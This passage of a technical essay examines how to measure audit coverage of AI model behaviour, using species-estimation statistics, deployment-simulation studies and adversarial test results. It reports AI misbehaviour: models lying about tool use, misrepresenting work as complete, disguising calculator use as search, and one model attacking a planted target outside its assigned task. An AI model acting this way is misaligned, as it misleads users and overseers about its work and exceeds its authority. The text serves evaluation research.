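Chance also affects Chao1 more than Good–Turing, because Chao1 squares one small count and divides by another. If the sample had contained 57 singletons and 16 clusters seen twice, Chao1's minimum would be about 302 clusters and the estimated unseen mass would be 0.57 per cent. With 43 singletons and 24 clusters seen twice, the minimum would be about 239 and the unseen mass 0.43 per cent.

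Chao and colleagues estimated both fractions for eight real surveys, including surveys of trees, corals and ostracods, which are small crustaceans whose shells survive as fossils. For the trees and corals, they counted the places where each species occurred instead of counting individuals.

| Survey | Species seen | C_0, at most, % | C_1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil ostracods, Miocene | 26 | 81.0 | 97.7 |
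| Fossil ostracods, Pliocene | 167 | 79.0 | 98.8 |
| Spiders, open forest | 74 | 76.3 | 98.6 |
| Spiders, closed forest | 44 | 60.3 | 98.9 |
| Woody plants, monsoon forest | 329 | 78.0 | 98.9 |
| Woody plants, cloud forest | 239 | 77.6 | 98.2 |
| Corals, Madagascar area | 437 | 73.7 | 99.5 |
| Corals, Coral Triangle | 386 | 91.5 | 99.1 |

The estimates of C_0 range over 31 points and those of C_1 over less than two. The closed-forest spider survey has a C_0 estimate 16 points lower than the open-forest survey and a slightly higher C_1 estimate, although the confidence intervals overlap. Chao and colleagues also projected how many species each survey would find if it were twice as large. The projected number did not level off in any of the eight surveys, so they treat the C_0 figures only as upper limits.

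The coral figures also show a limit of C_1. The Madagascar area has the highest C_1 in the table, but Chao and colleagues think it is probably severely under-sampled. Good–Turing estimates only what is missing from the population the sample represents, so it can't account for places nobody surveyed. Similarly, a census of consumer chats gives no estimate of unseen behaviour among business customers.

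When the total number of species cannot be estimated reliably, Chao and colleagues recommend comparing samples at equal coverage, meaning at the same C_1. This makes a large difference in the ostracod data. The traditional method reduces each sample to 50 specimens, which gives 13.6 species for the Miocene and 21.3 for the Pliocene, a ratio of 1.6. However, 50 specimens cover about 88 per cent of the individuals in the Miocene group and only 74 per cent in the Pliocene group. When both samples cover 99.3 per cent, the numbers are 30.2 and 185.5, a ratio of 6.1. An auditor could compare the variety of behaviour in two models the same way, using samples that cover an equal share of each model's traffic instead of equal numbers of conversations.

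### Small samples and long forecasts

The singleton fraction, f_1/n, estimates the unseen mass poorly when the sample is very small. In the example of 103 species, each of the three observations belongs to a different species, so f_1/n is 100 per cent, although the true unseen mass is 5 per cent.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) studies this problem and includes an example in which a language model was asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers fell into six clusters by meaning, with 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 answers. Good–Turing gives an unseen mass of 3/15, or 20 per cent. To have a true value for comparison, the paper assumes that another 21 meanings exist, each with a 1 per cent chance of appearing, which makes the true unseen mass 21 per cent.

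In the example from Vipulanandan and colleagues, Chao1 estimates that at least 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 meanings are missing from the sample, and 21 actually are. They say the estimate is too high because they compare it with the 1.03 new meanings expected in the next five answers, but Chao1 estimates the total number missing. By that estimate, the sample contains up to 73 per cent of all meanings, when it actually contains 6 of 27, or 22 per cent. The estimate of the unseen mass is off by only one point in the same example, but this is partly luck, since one singleton more or fewer would have moved it by almost seven points.

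Their remedy pulls an estimate towards 50 per cent when it depends heavily on singletons. In 360 experiments on artificial distributions and text, the adjusted estimates were competitive overall and improved stability most in small samples with long tails. On the artificial data, the adjusted estimate of unseen mass performed about as well as plain Good–Turing. The correction matters little for a large census. With their settings, it would raise the 0.50 per cent in the invented case to about 0.53 per cent.

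A related formula, Good–Toulmin, predicts how many new clusters will appear if the auditor collects t·n more conversations:

t·f_1 − t²·f_2 + t³·f_3 − …

In the invented case, another 1,000 conversations (t = 0.1) should reveal about five new clusters. An auditor can check this prediction by collecting those conversations. The formula works well up to a doubling of the sample (t = 1) but can become unstable beyond that, as Vipulanandan and colleagues note, because the powers of t magnify chance variation in the counts. Predicting the number of clusters in ten million conversations from a sample of 10,000 would need t = 999, so this formula cannot estimate C_0 for a service's whole traffic either.

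### Labelling mistakes

A false positive is a conversation wrongly labelled as showing a behaviour. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.01 per cent of conversations, and a labeller catches every real case but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, it flags the one real case and about ten others, so about 9 per cent of the flagged cases are real. The behaviour's estimated traffic share is then 0.11 per cent, eleven times the true share.

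This error shifts C_1 by a tenth of a point. It doesn't change C_0 if the behaviour was already on the list, but if the behaviour never occurs, the false positives add a spurious cluster. If an analyst looks for 50 behaviours that the model never shows, about ten conversations will be flagged for each, and the 200 clusters become 250. A method that found 120 of the original 200 then drops from 60 to 48 per cent on C_0. The false positives together make up about 5 per cent of the sample, so C_1 can also shift by up to 5 points.

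A bigger sample does not help, because false positives and real cases increase at the same rate. The analyst could subtract the expected false positives, but to estimate a share of 0.01 per cent they would need to know the false-positive rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. Reading the flagged conversations is easier, because there are only about 11 in the sample of 10,000 and about 1,100 in a million.

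When a labeller can propose new clusters, its mistakes may instead appear as singletons. Biologists who identify microbes from DNA have the same problem, because a misread sequence can look like a new species. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, warn that these false singletons seriously distort estimates of diversity. If 20 of the 50 singletons in the invented case were mistakes, correcting them would leave 180 clusters, 30 of them seen once. The Chao1 minimum would fall from 262 to about 202. If all 120 clusters the method found are real, the upper limit on C_0 would rise from 46 to 59 per cent. The estimated unseen mass would fall only from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent.

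Chiu and Chao estimate the true number of singletons from the clusters seen two, three and four times, assuming those counts are reliable. Kortmann and colleagues used this method on their insect data and removed the surplus singletons at random. They repeated the removal five times, and their later results varied only slightly. An auditor of conversations can also reread all 50 singletons and correct the labels directly.

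The clustering program can also make f_1 meaningless. Clio's k-means step would assign any new conversation to the nearest existing cluster, so no conversation could count as a new behaviour. To use Good–Turing or Chao1, the analyst needs a rule that can place a conversation outside every existing cluster, such as written definitions or a maximum distance from a cluster's centre.

### Small clusters withheld for privacy

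Privacy minimums like Clio's remove the counts that these estimates use. If a developer in the invented case published only the clusters with at least three conversations, the 50 clusters seen once and the 20 seen twice would be missing, leaving 130 of the 200.

The 70 withheld clusters contain 90 conversations, or 0.9 per cent of the sample, so C_1 changes by less than one percentage point. The effect on C_0 depends on how many of them were among the 120 clusters that the method found. C_0 rises from 60 to 92 per cent if none were, and falls to 38 per cent if all were. Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster can affect C_1 more, because a withheld cluster could then contain hundreds of conversations from one person.

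A shortened list can also look complete. With no singletons left, Good–Turing estimates an unseen mass of zero, and Chao1 becomes zero divided by zero. Kortmann and colleagues object to deleting singletons because it discards real rare species and invalidates the methods that depend on singleton counts.

Even within microbiology, programs treat singletons differently. According to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*, the error-correction program DADA2 removes them while DEBLUR keeps them, so estimates of richness are hard to compare if a study does not report which program it used. An AI developer could avoid this problem by calculating both C_0 and C_1 before removing any clusters. It could also publish f_1 and f_2 without describing the clusters they count, so that outsiders could estimate the unseen mass without learning what anyone had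 said.

### Several conversations from one user

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume independent draws. Conversations drawn individually at random from a week's complete log meet this assumption for that week's traffic, even if some people used the service far more than others. The assumption fails if the analyst samples users and then takes all their conversations. It is also doubtful if the analyst wants to generalise to next month's users, because one person's habits may make a behaviour look common.

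Ecologists have this difficulty with trees, because those of one species often grow in groups. For the woody plants in the table, Chao and colleagues counted each species once per plot, however many individuals grew there. An auditor can treat users as plots and record only whether each cluster appeared for each user. The number of clusters seen in exactly one user, Q_1, then replaces f_1, and the number seen in exactly two, Q_2, replaces f_2. The resulting lower bound on the total number of clusters, Chao2, is approximately the number seen plus Q_1²/(2Q_2).

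Suppose the 10,000 conversations in the invented case came from a sample of users, and 40 of the clusters that looked common each came from a single user. Together with the 50 singletons, they bring Q_1 to 90. If Q_2 is 20, the minimum number of clusters rises from 262 to about 402, and the maximum C_0 for a method that found 120 clusters falls from 46 to 30 per cent.

To estimate the unseen mass, the auditor divides Q_1 by the total number of user–behaviour pairs. With 8,000 pairs, the estimate is 1.1 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. It is a share of pairs, not conversations, so a person who met the same behaviour 50 times counts as much as one who met it once.

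A few very active accounts can distort C_1 more than C_0. Using Clio, Tamkin and colleagues found a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search engines. If a network like this produced 5 per cent of a service's conversations, all showing one behaviour, a sample of users might include most of its accounts or none. That could change C_1 by about 5 percentage points, but would change C_0 by only one cluster.

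## Which weighting supports which safety claim

A coverage figure becomes part of a safety argument when someone draws a conclusion from it. Three conclusions are easy to confuse:

- the traffic claim, that few conversations involve behaviour nobody has found;
- the kinds claim, that few kinds of behaviour remain unfound;
- the severity claim, that no severe behaviour remains unfound.

Suppose an audit of the invented ten-cluster census misses only cluster 10, where the model gives dangerous help after first refusing. Its C_1 is 99.99 per cent and its C_0 is 90 per cent. Another audit misses only cluster 1, plain compliance. Its C_0 is also 90 per cent, but its C_1 is 60 per cent. Most people would consider it far more serious to miss the dangerous help, yet C_0 is the same for both audits and C_1 is higher for the one that misses it.

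### The premises behind each claim

C_1 bears directly on the traffic claim, because 1 − C_1 is the share of sampled conversations in clusters that the audit missed. The full argument has four premises:

1. The clusters that the audit found hold a share C_1 of the sampled conversations.
2. The unseen mass is at most u.
3. The audit found the whole of each cluster it counts as found, and not just one example.
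4. Future traffic resembles the sample.

At most 1 − (1 − u)·C_1 of future conversations therefore involve unfound behaviour. If C_1 is 99 per cent and u is 0.5 per cent, the limit is about 1.5 per cent. An auditor can estimate u well with the Good–Turing method. The auditor can also relax the third premise by replacing c_i with s_i, the proportion of each cluster's conversations that the audit catches. The fourth premise is harder to ensure, because users and products change.

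The kinds claim depends on C_0 and requires a list fixed in advance for reasons unrelated to the score. Otherwise, an analyst can raise or lower C_0 by splitting clusters. If the list has K items, K·(1 − C_0) of them remain unfound, so a C_0 of 95 per cent over 20 prohibited behaviours leaves one unfound. To extend that conclusion to everything the model does, the auditor would need an upper limit on the number of kinds missing from the list, but Chao1 gives only a lower limit.

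The severity claim requires that the list contain every severe behaviour and that the audit found every severe item on it. A coverage fraction below 100 per cent cannot establish that the audit found them all, because any missed cluster could be severe. A score of 100 per cent would establish this under either weighting, provided every cluster has some traffic. Even then, neither fraction is evidence that the list is complete, because both leave out behaviour absent from the sample.

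### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tested how much it can learn about a model from ordinary traffic before releasing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent conversations with a model already in use, pick user messages uniformly at random, and delete everything after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next reply.

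An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any important ones, then freeze the instructions that another model, GPT-5 Thinking, uses to grade the replies for each category. The share of replies in a category is the forecast of its frequency after release, which the researchers later check by applying the same graders to real traffic. The method supplies much of what the traffic claim needs, because it estimates the traffic shares of known clusters of misbehaviour and looks for unknown ones. However, it does not produce a coverage fraction.

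The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, programming agents, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of consumer use.

Of the 20 categories tracked, eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine concern either misaligned conduct, such as lying about tools, or signs that the model knows it is being tested. The table shows rates for ten of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies.

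| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
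| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 7.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 of the comparable rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54 per cent). Three of the six failures of Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where every model had an unsafe rate of 0.0 per cent on those prompts. When smaller changes are included, the gap narrows to 20 of 27 correct for the simulation and 16 of 27 for Challenging Prompts.

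The size of the rates was harder to forecast. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's account for general readers. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The predecessor's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer forecast.

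To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers accept that errors of this size currently limit how far anyone can rely on the method. For the traffic claim, however, the error amounts to just 33.5 replies in 100,000, so it could change C_1 by only about 0.03 percentage points.

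In the same study, a count of categories and a frequency-sensitive score led to different conclusions. The researchers compared the simulation with a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 categories and the simple forecast in 9. But the simulation did slightly worse on the average of a statistical score that measures how surprising the observed number of cases is under each forecast, and the test gave no support to the hypothesis that it was better (p = 0.66). For a given relative error, that score is roughly proportional to a category's frequency, so common categories dominate the average. The simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts was enough on its own to reverse the result.

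Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Later they corrected two errors in the figures for the competing forecasts. The simulation's rate estimates still beat those from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result should no longer count as confirmatory.

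They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003 per cent of ChatGPT traffic. The threshold comes from the sample size. A type with that frequency should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance that it appears fewer than ten times is 0.5 per cent. If there are at most ten new types, the chance that any of those above the threshold appears fewer than ten times is at most 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the audit detects every type that appears at least ten times. The audit of real traffic found no new types.

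This is good evidence for the traffic claim, at least for misaligned behaviour in the traffic sampled. Under the same assumptions, ten new types just below the threshold would together make up less than 0.03 per cent of replies. It is much weaker evidence for the kinds claim, because the limit of ten types is an assumption. A thousand types at 0.0002 per cent each would make up only 0.2 per cent of replies, and each would appear once or twice in the sample on average. The calculation does not show that the audit would notice any of them.

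The assumption about the audit's sensitivity has little support so far. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. Their audit would have caught it before release, but they call this limited evidence because it covers only one, relatively common behaviour.

OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its release documents. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that forecasts from the simulated environment had a median error of a factor of 1.2, with larger errors in less frequent categories. OpenAI attributes most of that pattern to chance and warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Larger errors and imprecise labels both matter more when assessing a rare, severe behaviour than when calculating C_1.

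### One failure in ten million

Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5 per cent

An audit would need to sample about 30 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. In a service with an illustrative 100 million conversations a week, users would meet it about ten times a week. An audit that missed only this failure would have a C_1 of 99.99999 per cent.

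OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages, and the failure in that example is much rarer. It therefore recommends simulation for the range of problems that ordinary traffic is likely to contain, and reserves adversarial testing and targeted analysis for rare, severe ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also notes that a model may respond safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information when it processes billions of requests. Auditors can search for such cases by oversampling them and then correcting for the oversampling, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does for rare harmful replies to a given prompt.

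A perfect result on a targeted test does not establish the severity claim either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very difficult hacking exercises in which researchers planted an easier target outside the assigned task. At the highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that Astra would respect every limit on its authority, because the exercises used only two planted services in one unusual setting.

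### The case for counting kinds equally

The strongest reason to use equal weights is that with traffic weights, a few common behaviours dominate the result. In OpenAI's data for GPT-5.4, the 20 observed rates total about 1,444 labels per 100,000 replies. Fabricated facts, misrepresented work, concealed uncertainty and lies about tools account for 72 per cent of those labels.

Suppose a hypothetical audit found all the categories except five: help with self-harm, help with violent wrongdoing, extremism, sexual content involving minors, and the reinforcement of delusional or manic beliefs. At OpenAI's rates, its label-weighted coverage would be 97.1 per cent, and the five missing categories would make up about 0.04 per cent of all replies at most. Its count-weighted coverage would be 75 per cent, which would give a reader much more reason to ask what is missing.

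A summary score can also hide rare behaviour, even in a test designed to provoke it. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, collected replies from 15 models to 10,000 ordinary prompts and ranked the models by how often a judge found anything misaligned. They then compared this ranking with one from Petri, whose staged conversations target severe problems such as deception and resistance to oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of their 55 pairs were in the same order. This may be because everyday failures predict how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also raise a more cautious possibility, that common failures such as excessive compliance and invented facts drive much of Petri's overall score. They do not know which explanation is right. If the cautious one is, results for each kind of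 behaviour would be more informative than the total.

One argument against equal weights is that rare behaviour is not necessarily dangerous. In the rarest of OpenAI's 20 categories, at 2.2 cases per 100,000, the model remarks in its reasoning that it is being evaluated. Fabricated facts are almost 150 times as common and could easily do more harm in total, for instance when people rely on them for medical or legal decisions.

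One argument for equal weights is that rare behaviours are the most likely to have escaped attention, since users complain about common faults. This is plausible as a general tendency, but calculator hacking is a counterexample. When it appeared in GPT-5.1, it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, and OpenAI was not yet tracking it. One case is weak evidence, however, and a method that detects only fairly common behaviour will miss rare behaviours that have also escaped attention.

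Harmless clusters also dilute the dangerous ones. Suppose a list has 1,000 clusters, of which ten are dangerous and 990 are harmless quirks of style. An audit that finds all the quirks and none of the dangers has a C_0 of 99 per cent, while one that finds all ten dangers and 490 quirks scores 50 per cent. Removing harmless behaviour from the list, as OpenAI did with its categories, helps, but the improvement comes from a judgement about harm and not from equal weighting. Even in OpenAI's list, equal weights would give a model's claim to have had experiences in the physical world the same weight as its helping with a violent crime.

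If an audit finds 999 of 1,000 clusters, its C_0 is 99.9 per cent even if the missing one could kill people. Any average has this weakness, and missing a rare cluster would usually lower C_1 even less. That is a reason to prefer C_0 to C_1, but it does not support the severity claim. Publishing the names of the missed clusters alongside the fraction would help readers see whether the gap was a verbal habit or instructions for making a weapon.

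An auditor can account for severity by estimating h_i, the average harm of a conversation in cluster i, and dividing the sum of h_i·p_i·c_i by the sum of h_i·p_i. In the invented census, suppose only two clusters are harmful: invented facts, with 3 per cent of traffic and a harm of 1, and dangerous help, with 0.01 per cent and a harm of 1,000. An audit that missed only the dangerous help would score 3/(3 + 10), or 23 per cent. If the harm of dangerous help were 100, the score would be 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent. The measure makes the omission visible, but the score depends heavily on the harm estimates, which are hard to make, and a behaviour with an estimated share of zero gets no weight however severe it is. A cruder approach is to count only cases above a severity cut-off. OpenAI did this in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, where Astra received about 53 per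 cent fewer flags at severity 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the traffic changes

The traffic claim is usually about next month's conversations, but the census covers last month's. If the traffic share of each cluster i changes from p_i to q_i and the audit's findings stay the same, C_1 changes by the sum of (q_i − p_i)·c_i over all clusters.

This sum is as large as possible when the found clusters are exactly those that gained traffic, and as negative as possible when they are exactly those that lost it. Total gains equal total losses, because both sets of shares add up to 1. C_1 therefore cannot rise or fall by more than

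½ · (|q_1 − p_1| + |q_2 − p_2| + … + |q_K − p_K|)

which statisticians call the total variation distance between the old and new shares. It is the amount of traffic that would have to move between clusters to turn one mix into the other.

Suppose 8 percentage points of traffic in the invented census move from plain compliance to other clusters, 5 to invented facts and 3 to dangerous help. Method A had found only the four most common clusters, and its coverage falls from 90 to 82 per cent, the largest drop the bound allows. The bound is useful because an auditor can calculate it without knowing what any method has found. A new behaviour can be included as a cluster whose old share was zero.

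C_0 stays the same as long as the list and the findings do. This is convenient for comparing audits over time, but it means C_0 does not show when a missed behaviour becomes common. In OpenAI's figures, for example, lies about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 206.8 for GPT-5.4. An audit that had found the other 19 categories would have had a C_0 of 95 per cent for both models, but its label-weighted coverage would have fallen from 94.6 to 85.7 per cent. The total variation distance between the two sets of label shares is 13.8 points, which is the most that label-weighted coverage could have changed for any audit of these categories. The model had changed as well as the traffic, but the bound applies whatever the cause.

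If the new users also bring a behaviour that needs its own cluster, C_0 does change. Method A's score would fall from 4 out of 10 to 4 out of 11, or 36.4 per cent, even if the new cluster held a millionth of the traffic. The C_1 bound can also fail, because it assumes that the audit's findings apply equally well to the new conversations in a cluster. If the new users meet a form of flattery that was not in the audit, the method may catch a smaller proportion of the flattery cluster even if the cluster's share of traffic stays constant.

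Traffic can vary considerably without a new release. Williams and colleagues found that weekly rates of misbehaviour within a deployment typically varied more than they changed from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. They suggest using the most recent conversations available.

Williams and colleagues also tested much older traffic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The public data also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given category 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Public data is useful for outside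 researchers, who can't see a company's logs, but it would be weak support for a precise C_1.

The errors were much larger where usage had changed most. Sheahan and Carroll's companion analysis identified six categories closely tied to work with tools, including lies about tools and false promises to continue a task in the background. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. Even in a sample of 100,000, a behaviour needs a rate of about 0.003 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. The main study's threshold for new misbehaviour was similar, but it required about 20 expected appearances rather than three.

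### Users who look for the gaps

An adversarial user chooses conversations because they lead to bad behaviour. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 becomes an attack and every attack obtains the dangerous help of cluster 10. The total variation distance is about 0.1 points, so C_1 can fall by no more than that. Method A's C_1 would drop from 90 to 89.9 per cent, while dangerous help would become 11 times as common. Among the attackers' conversations, A's C_1 would be zero. A high C_1 for ordinary traffic is therefore no evidence of how the model behaves with people trying to misuse it.

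C_0 is relevant to attackers only in the special case where they try clusters at random. If one cluster in 1,000 is an unguarded weakness, an attacker who tries clusters at random without repeating any will need about 500 attempts on average to find it. A lower C_0 would mean fewer attempts. But a program can easily make 500 attempts, and attackers who learn from earlier replies or share their methods will need fewer.

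Tests against attackers often use a stricter score. In one set of tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card, automated attackers adjust their approach over several messages, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it withholds harmful help in all n. A model's average success rate can be much higher than its score on this measure. In a separate internal test of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts. If each attempt independently had the remaining 0.21 per cent chance of succeeding, an attacker making 100 attempts would have a 19 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

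Outside testers at Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems, also accounted for repeated attempts. They used 1,810 selected attacks to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the behaviours they tested. The average was 8.5 per cent for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are more relevant than C_0 or C_1 to the risk from a determined attacker, although they cover only the attacks in the collection.

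Deployment simulation cannot replace such tests. It replays messages that people wrote to an older model, so it contains no attacks that users devised after studying the new one. It also generates only a single reply, so an attacker has no chance to respond.

The appropriate weighting depends on how much harm one successful attempt can do. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, the blogger thezvi is not very concerned that a determined user can extract some hateful statements, provided such output is rare in practice, and welcomes OpenAI's move towards measuring real traffic. Traffic weights are appropriate for harms of this kind, which grow with the number of cases. They are a poor guide to the risk of a model helping with a biological weapon, where a single success could be catastrophic.

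## Searching for rare behaviours without misstating their frequency

An auditor looking for rare behaviour usually has to test for it more often than users encounter it. This need not distort the reported frequency if the auditor records how many tests went to each cluster and corrects for the uneven testing afterwards. The auditor can use one set of weights to choose where to test and another to report the result.

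The clusters in the invented census describe what the model did, but a tester can choose only what to ask. Suppose an auditor has a large log in which every user message is labelled with its conversation's cluster. The auditor samples messages from each cluster separately, sends them to a new version of the model, and counts dangerous help as a failure. Statisticians call groups sampled in this way strata.

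### The stratified estimator

If messages from cluster i fail with probability θ_i, the failure rate over all traffic is the sum of p_i·θ_i. An auditor who runs n_i tests in cluster i and sees x_i failures can estimate it as

p_1·(x_1/n_1) + p_2·(x_2/n_2) + … + p_K·(x_K/n_K)

If the auditor picks messages at random within each cluster, x_i/n_i equals θ_i on average, however many tests the cluster gets. The estimate is therefore correct on average under any allocation that tests every cluster at least once.

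Suppose the auditor can run 1,000 tests, and cluster 10 has 0.01 per cent of traffic and a 5 per cent failure rate. Testing in proportion to traffic gives cluster 10 an average of 0.1 tests and a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing a failure there. Equal allocation gives it 100 tests and raises that chance to 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent.

The auditor would expect five failures in those 100 tests. If no tests in other clusters fail, the estimate is 0.0001 × 5/100, or 5 in a million conversations. Dividing the five failures by all 1,000 tests would instead give 0.5 per cent, a thousand times too high.

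The auditor may also want the estimate to be as precise as possible. Its variance is the sum of p_i²·θ_i·(1 − θ_i)/n_i, so one more test in cluster i reduces the variance by roughly p_i²·θ_i·(1 − θ_i)/n_i². When these reductions differ between clusters, moving a test to the cluster with the larger one helps. The best allocation makes them all equal, which means

n_i proportional to p_i · √(θ_i·(1 − θ_i))

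The auditor has to guess the θ_i or estimate them in a first round of tests. If the θ_i are all equal, the rule reduces to testing in proportion to traffic.

This rule is a poor guide for finding rare failures. In the table, 1 per cent of messages from cluster 1 also fail, so the overall failure rate is about 0.4 per cent.

| How the auditor allocates 1,000 tests | Tests in cluster 10 | Chance of a failure there, % | Typical error in the overall rate, points |
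|---|---|---|---|
| By traffic | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Equally | 100 | 99.4 | 0.40 |
| For the smallest variance | 0.5 | about 3 | 0.13 |
| 100 to cluster 10, the rest by traffic | 100 | 99.4 | 0.21 |

Equal allocation finds the rare failure, but its estimate of the overall rate is typically off by as much as the rate itself. The last plan does nearly as well as traffic allocation on the overall rate and as well as equal allocation on cluster 10. An auditor who knows which rare clusters matter can therefore reserve some tests for them and lose little accuracy on the overall rate.

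The traffic share is often the least certain number in the calculation. If the 0.01 per cent comes from one conversation in a sample of 10,000, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share runs from about 0.0003 to 0.056 per cent. Even if the 5 per cent failure rate were exact, the true frequency could be from about 0.1 to 28 in a million conversations. Narrowing that range would take a larger census rather than more tests in the cluster.

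Collecting 100 real messages from cluster 10 would take a log of about a million conversations. Testers can write messages themselves, but the model may fail on these more or less often than on real ones, and multiplying the failure rate by the cluster's traffic share doesn't correct for that.

### What software testers argued about

Software engineers had a similar debate in the 1980s and 1990s. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, recommended allocating development effort according to use. An operational profile lists a system's operations, which are major tasks such as entering a phone number, and the probability of each (StickyMinds, *more reliable software faster and cheaper*). In the example in *Allocate test cases to operations based on operational profile* (1999), processing fax calls gets 15 per cent of the test cases. If a deadline cuts testing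 short, the most-used operations will have had the most tests. Williams (2014), in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, teaches testers to combine the profile with information about how critical each operation is.

Partition testing starts from a division of the possible inputs into subdomains and takes tests from each one, whereas random testing ignores the divisions. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared the two by their chance of finding at least one failure. If the overall failure rate is θ, n random tests find one with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^n. For partition testing the probability is

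1 − (1 − θ_1)^n_1 · (1 − θ_2)^n_2 · … · (1 − θ_K)^n_K

Hamlet and Taylor built on a 1984 simulation by Duran and Ntafos, which used 25 or 50 subdomains with one test in each. Each subdomain had a 2 per cent chance of failing almost always and otherwise failed less than 4.9 per cent of the time. Partition testing was only slightly better than random testing, which surprised most people. When Hamlet and Taylor varied the failure rates and the number of subdomains, random testing remained at least 80 per cent as effective as partition testing. When they made failure-prone subdomains less likely to come up in use, its relative effectiveness fell as low as 77 per cent. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by running more tests where failures are likely.

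The gap in the invented census, 0.5 against 99.4 per cent, is far larger because the failures in cluster 10 are much rarer, affecting 5 conversations in a million. In the case that Hamlet and Taylor reproduced from the 1984 study, about 4 per cent of all inputs failed, so random tests found failures easily.

Hamlet and Taylor also distinguish searching for failures from gaining confidence in a program. To be 99 per cent confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million successful tests drawn from typical use. One successful test in each of 100 subdomains supports only the claim that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. A second model, which counts hidden defects instead of failures in use, favoured random testing much more strongly, but they consider that model more questionable. They still call partition testing the only way to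 attack catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that they show up only when it is too late.

In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) compared partition testing with random testing mathematically rather than by simulation. Partition testing can be better than random testing, equal to it or much worse, depending on how well the subdomains group failing inputs together. They found that it is never worse when all subdomains are the same size and get the same number of tests.

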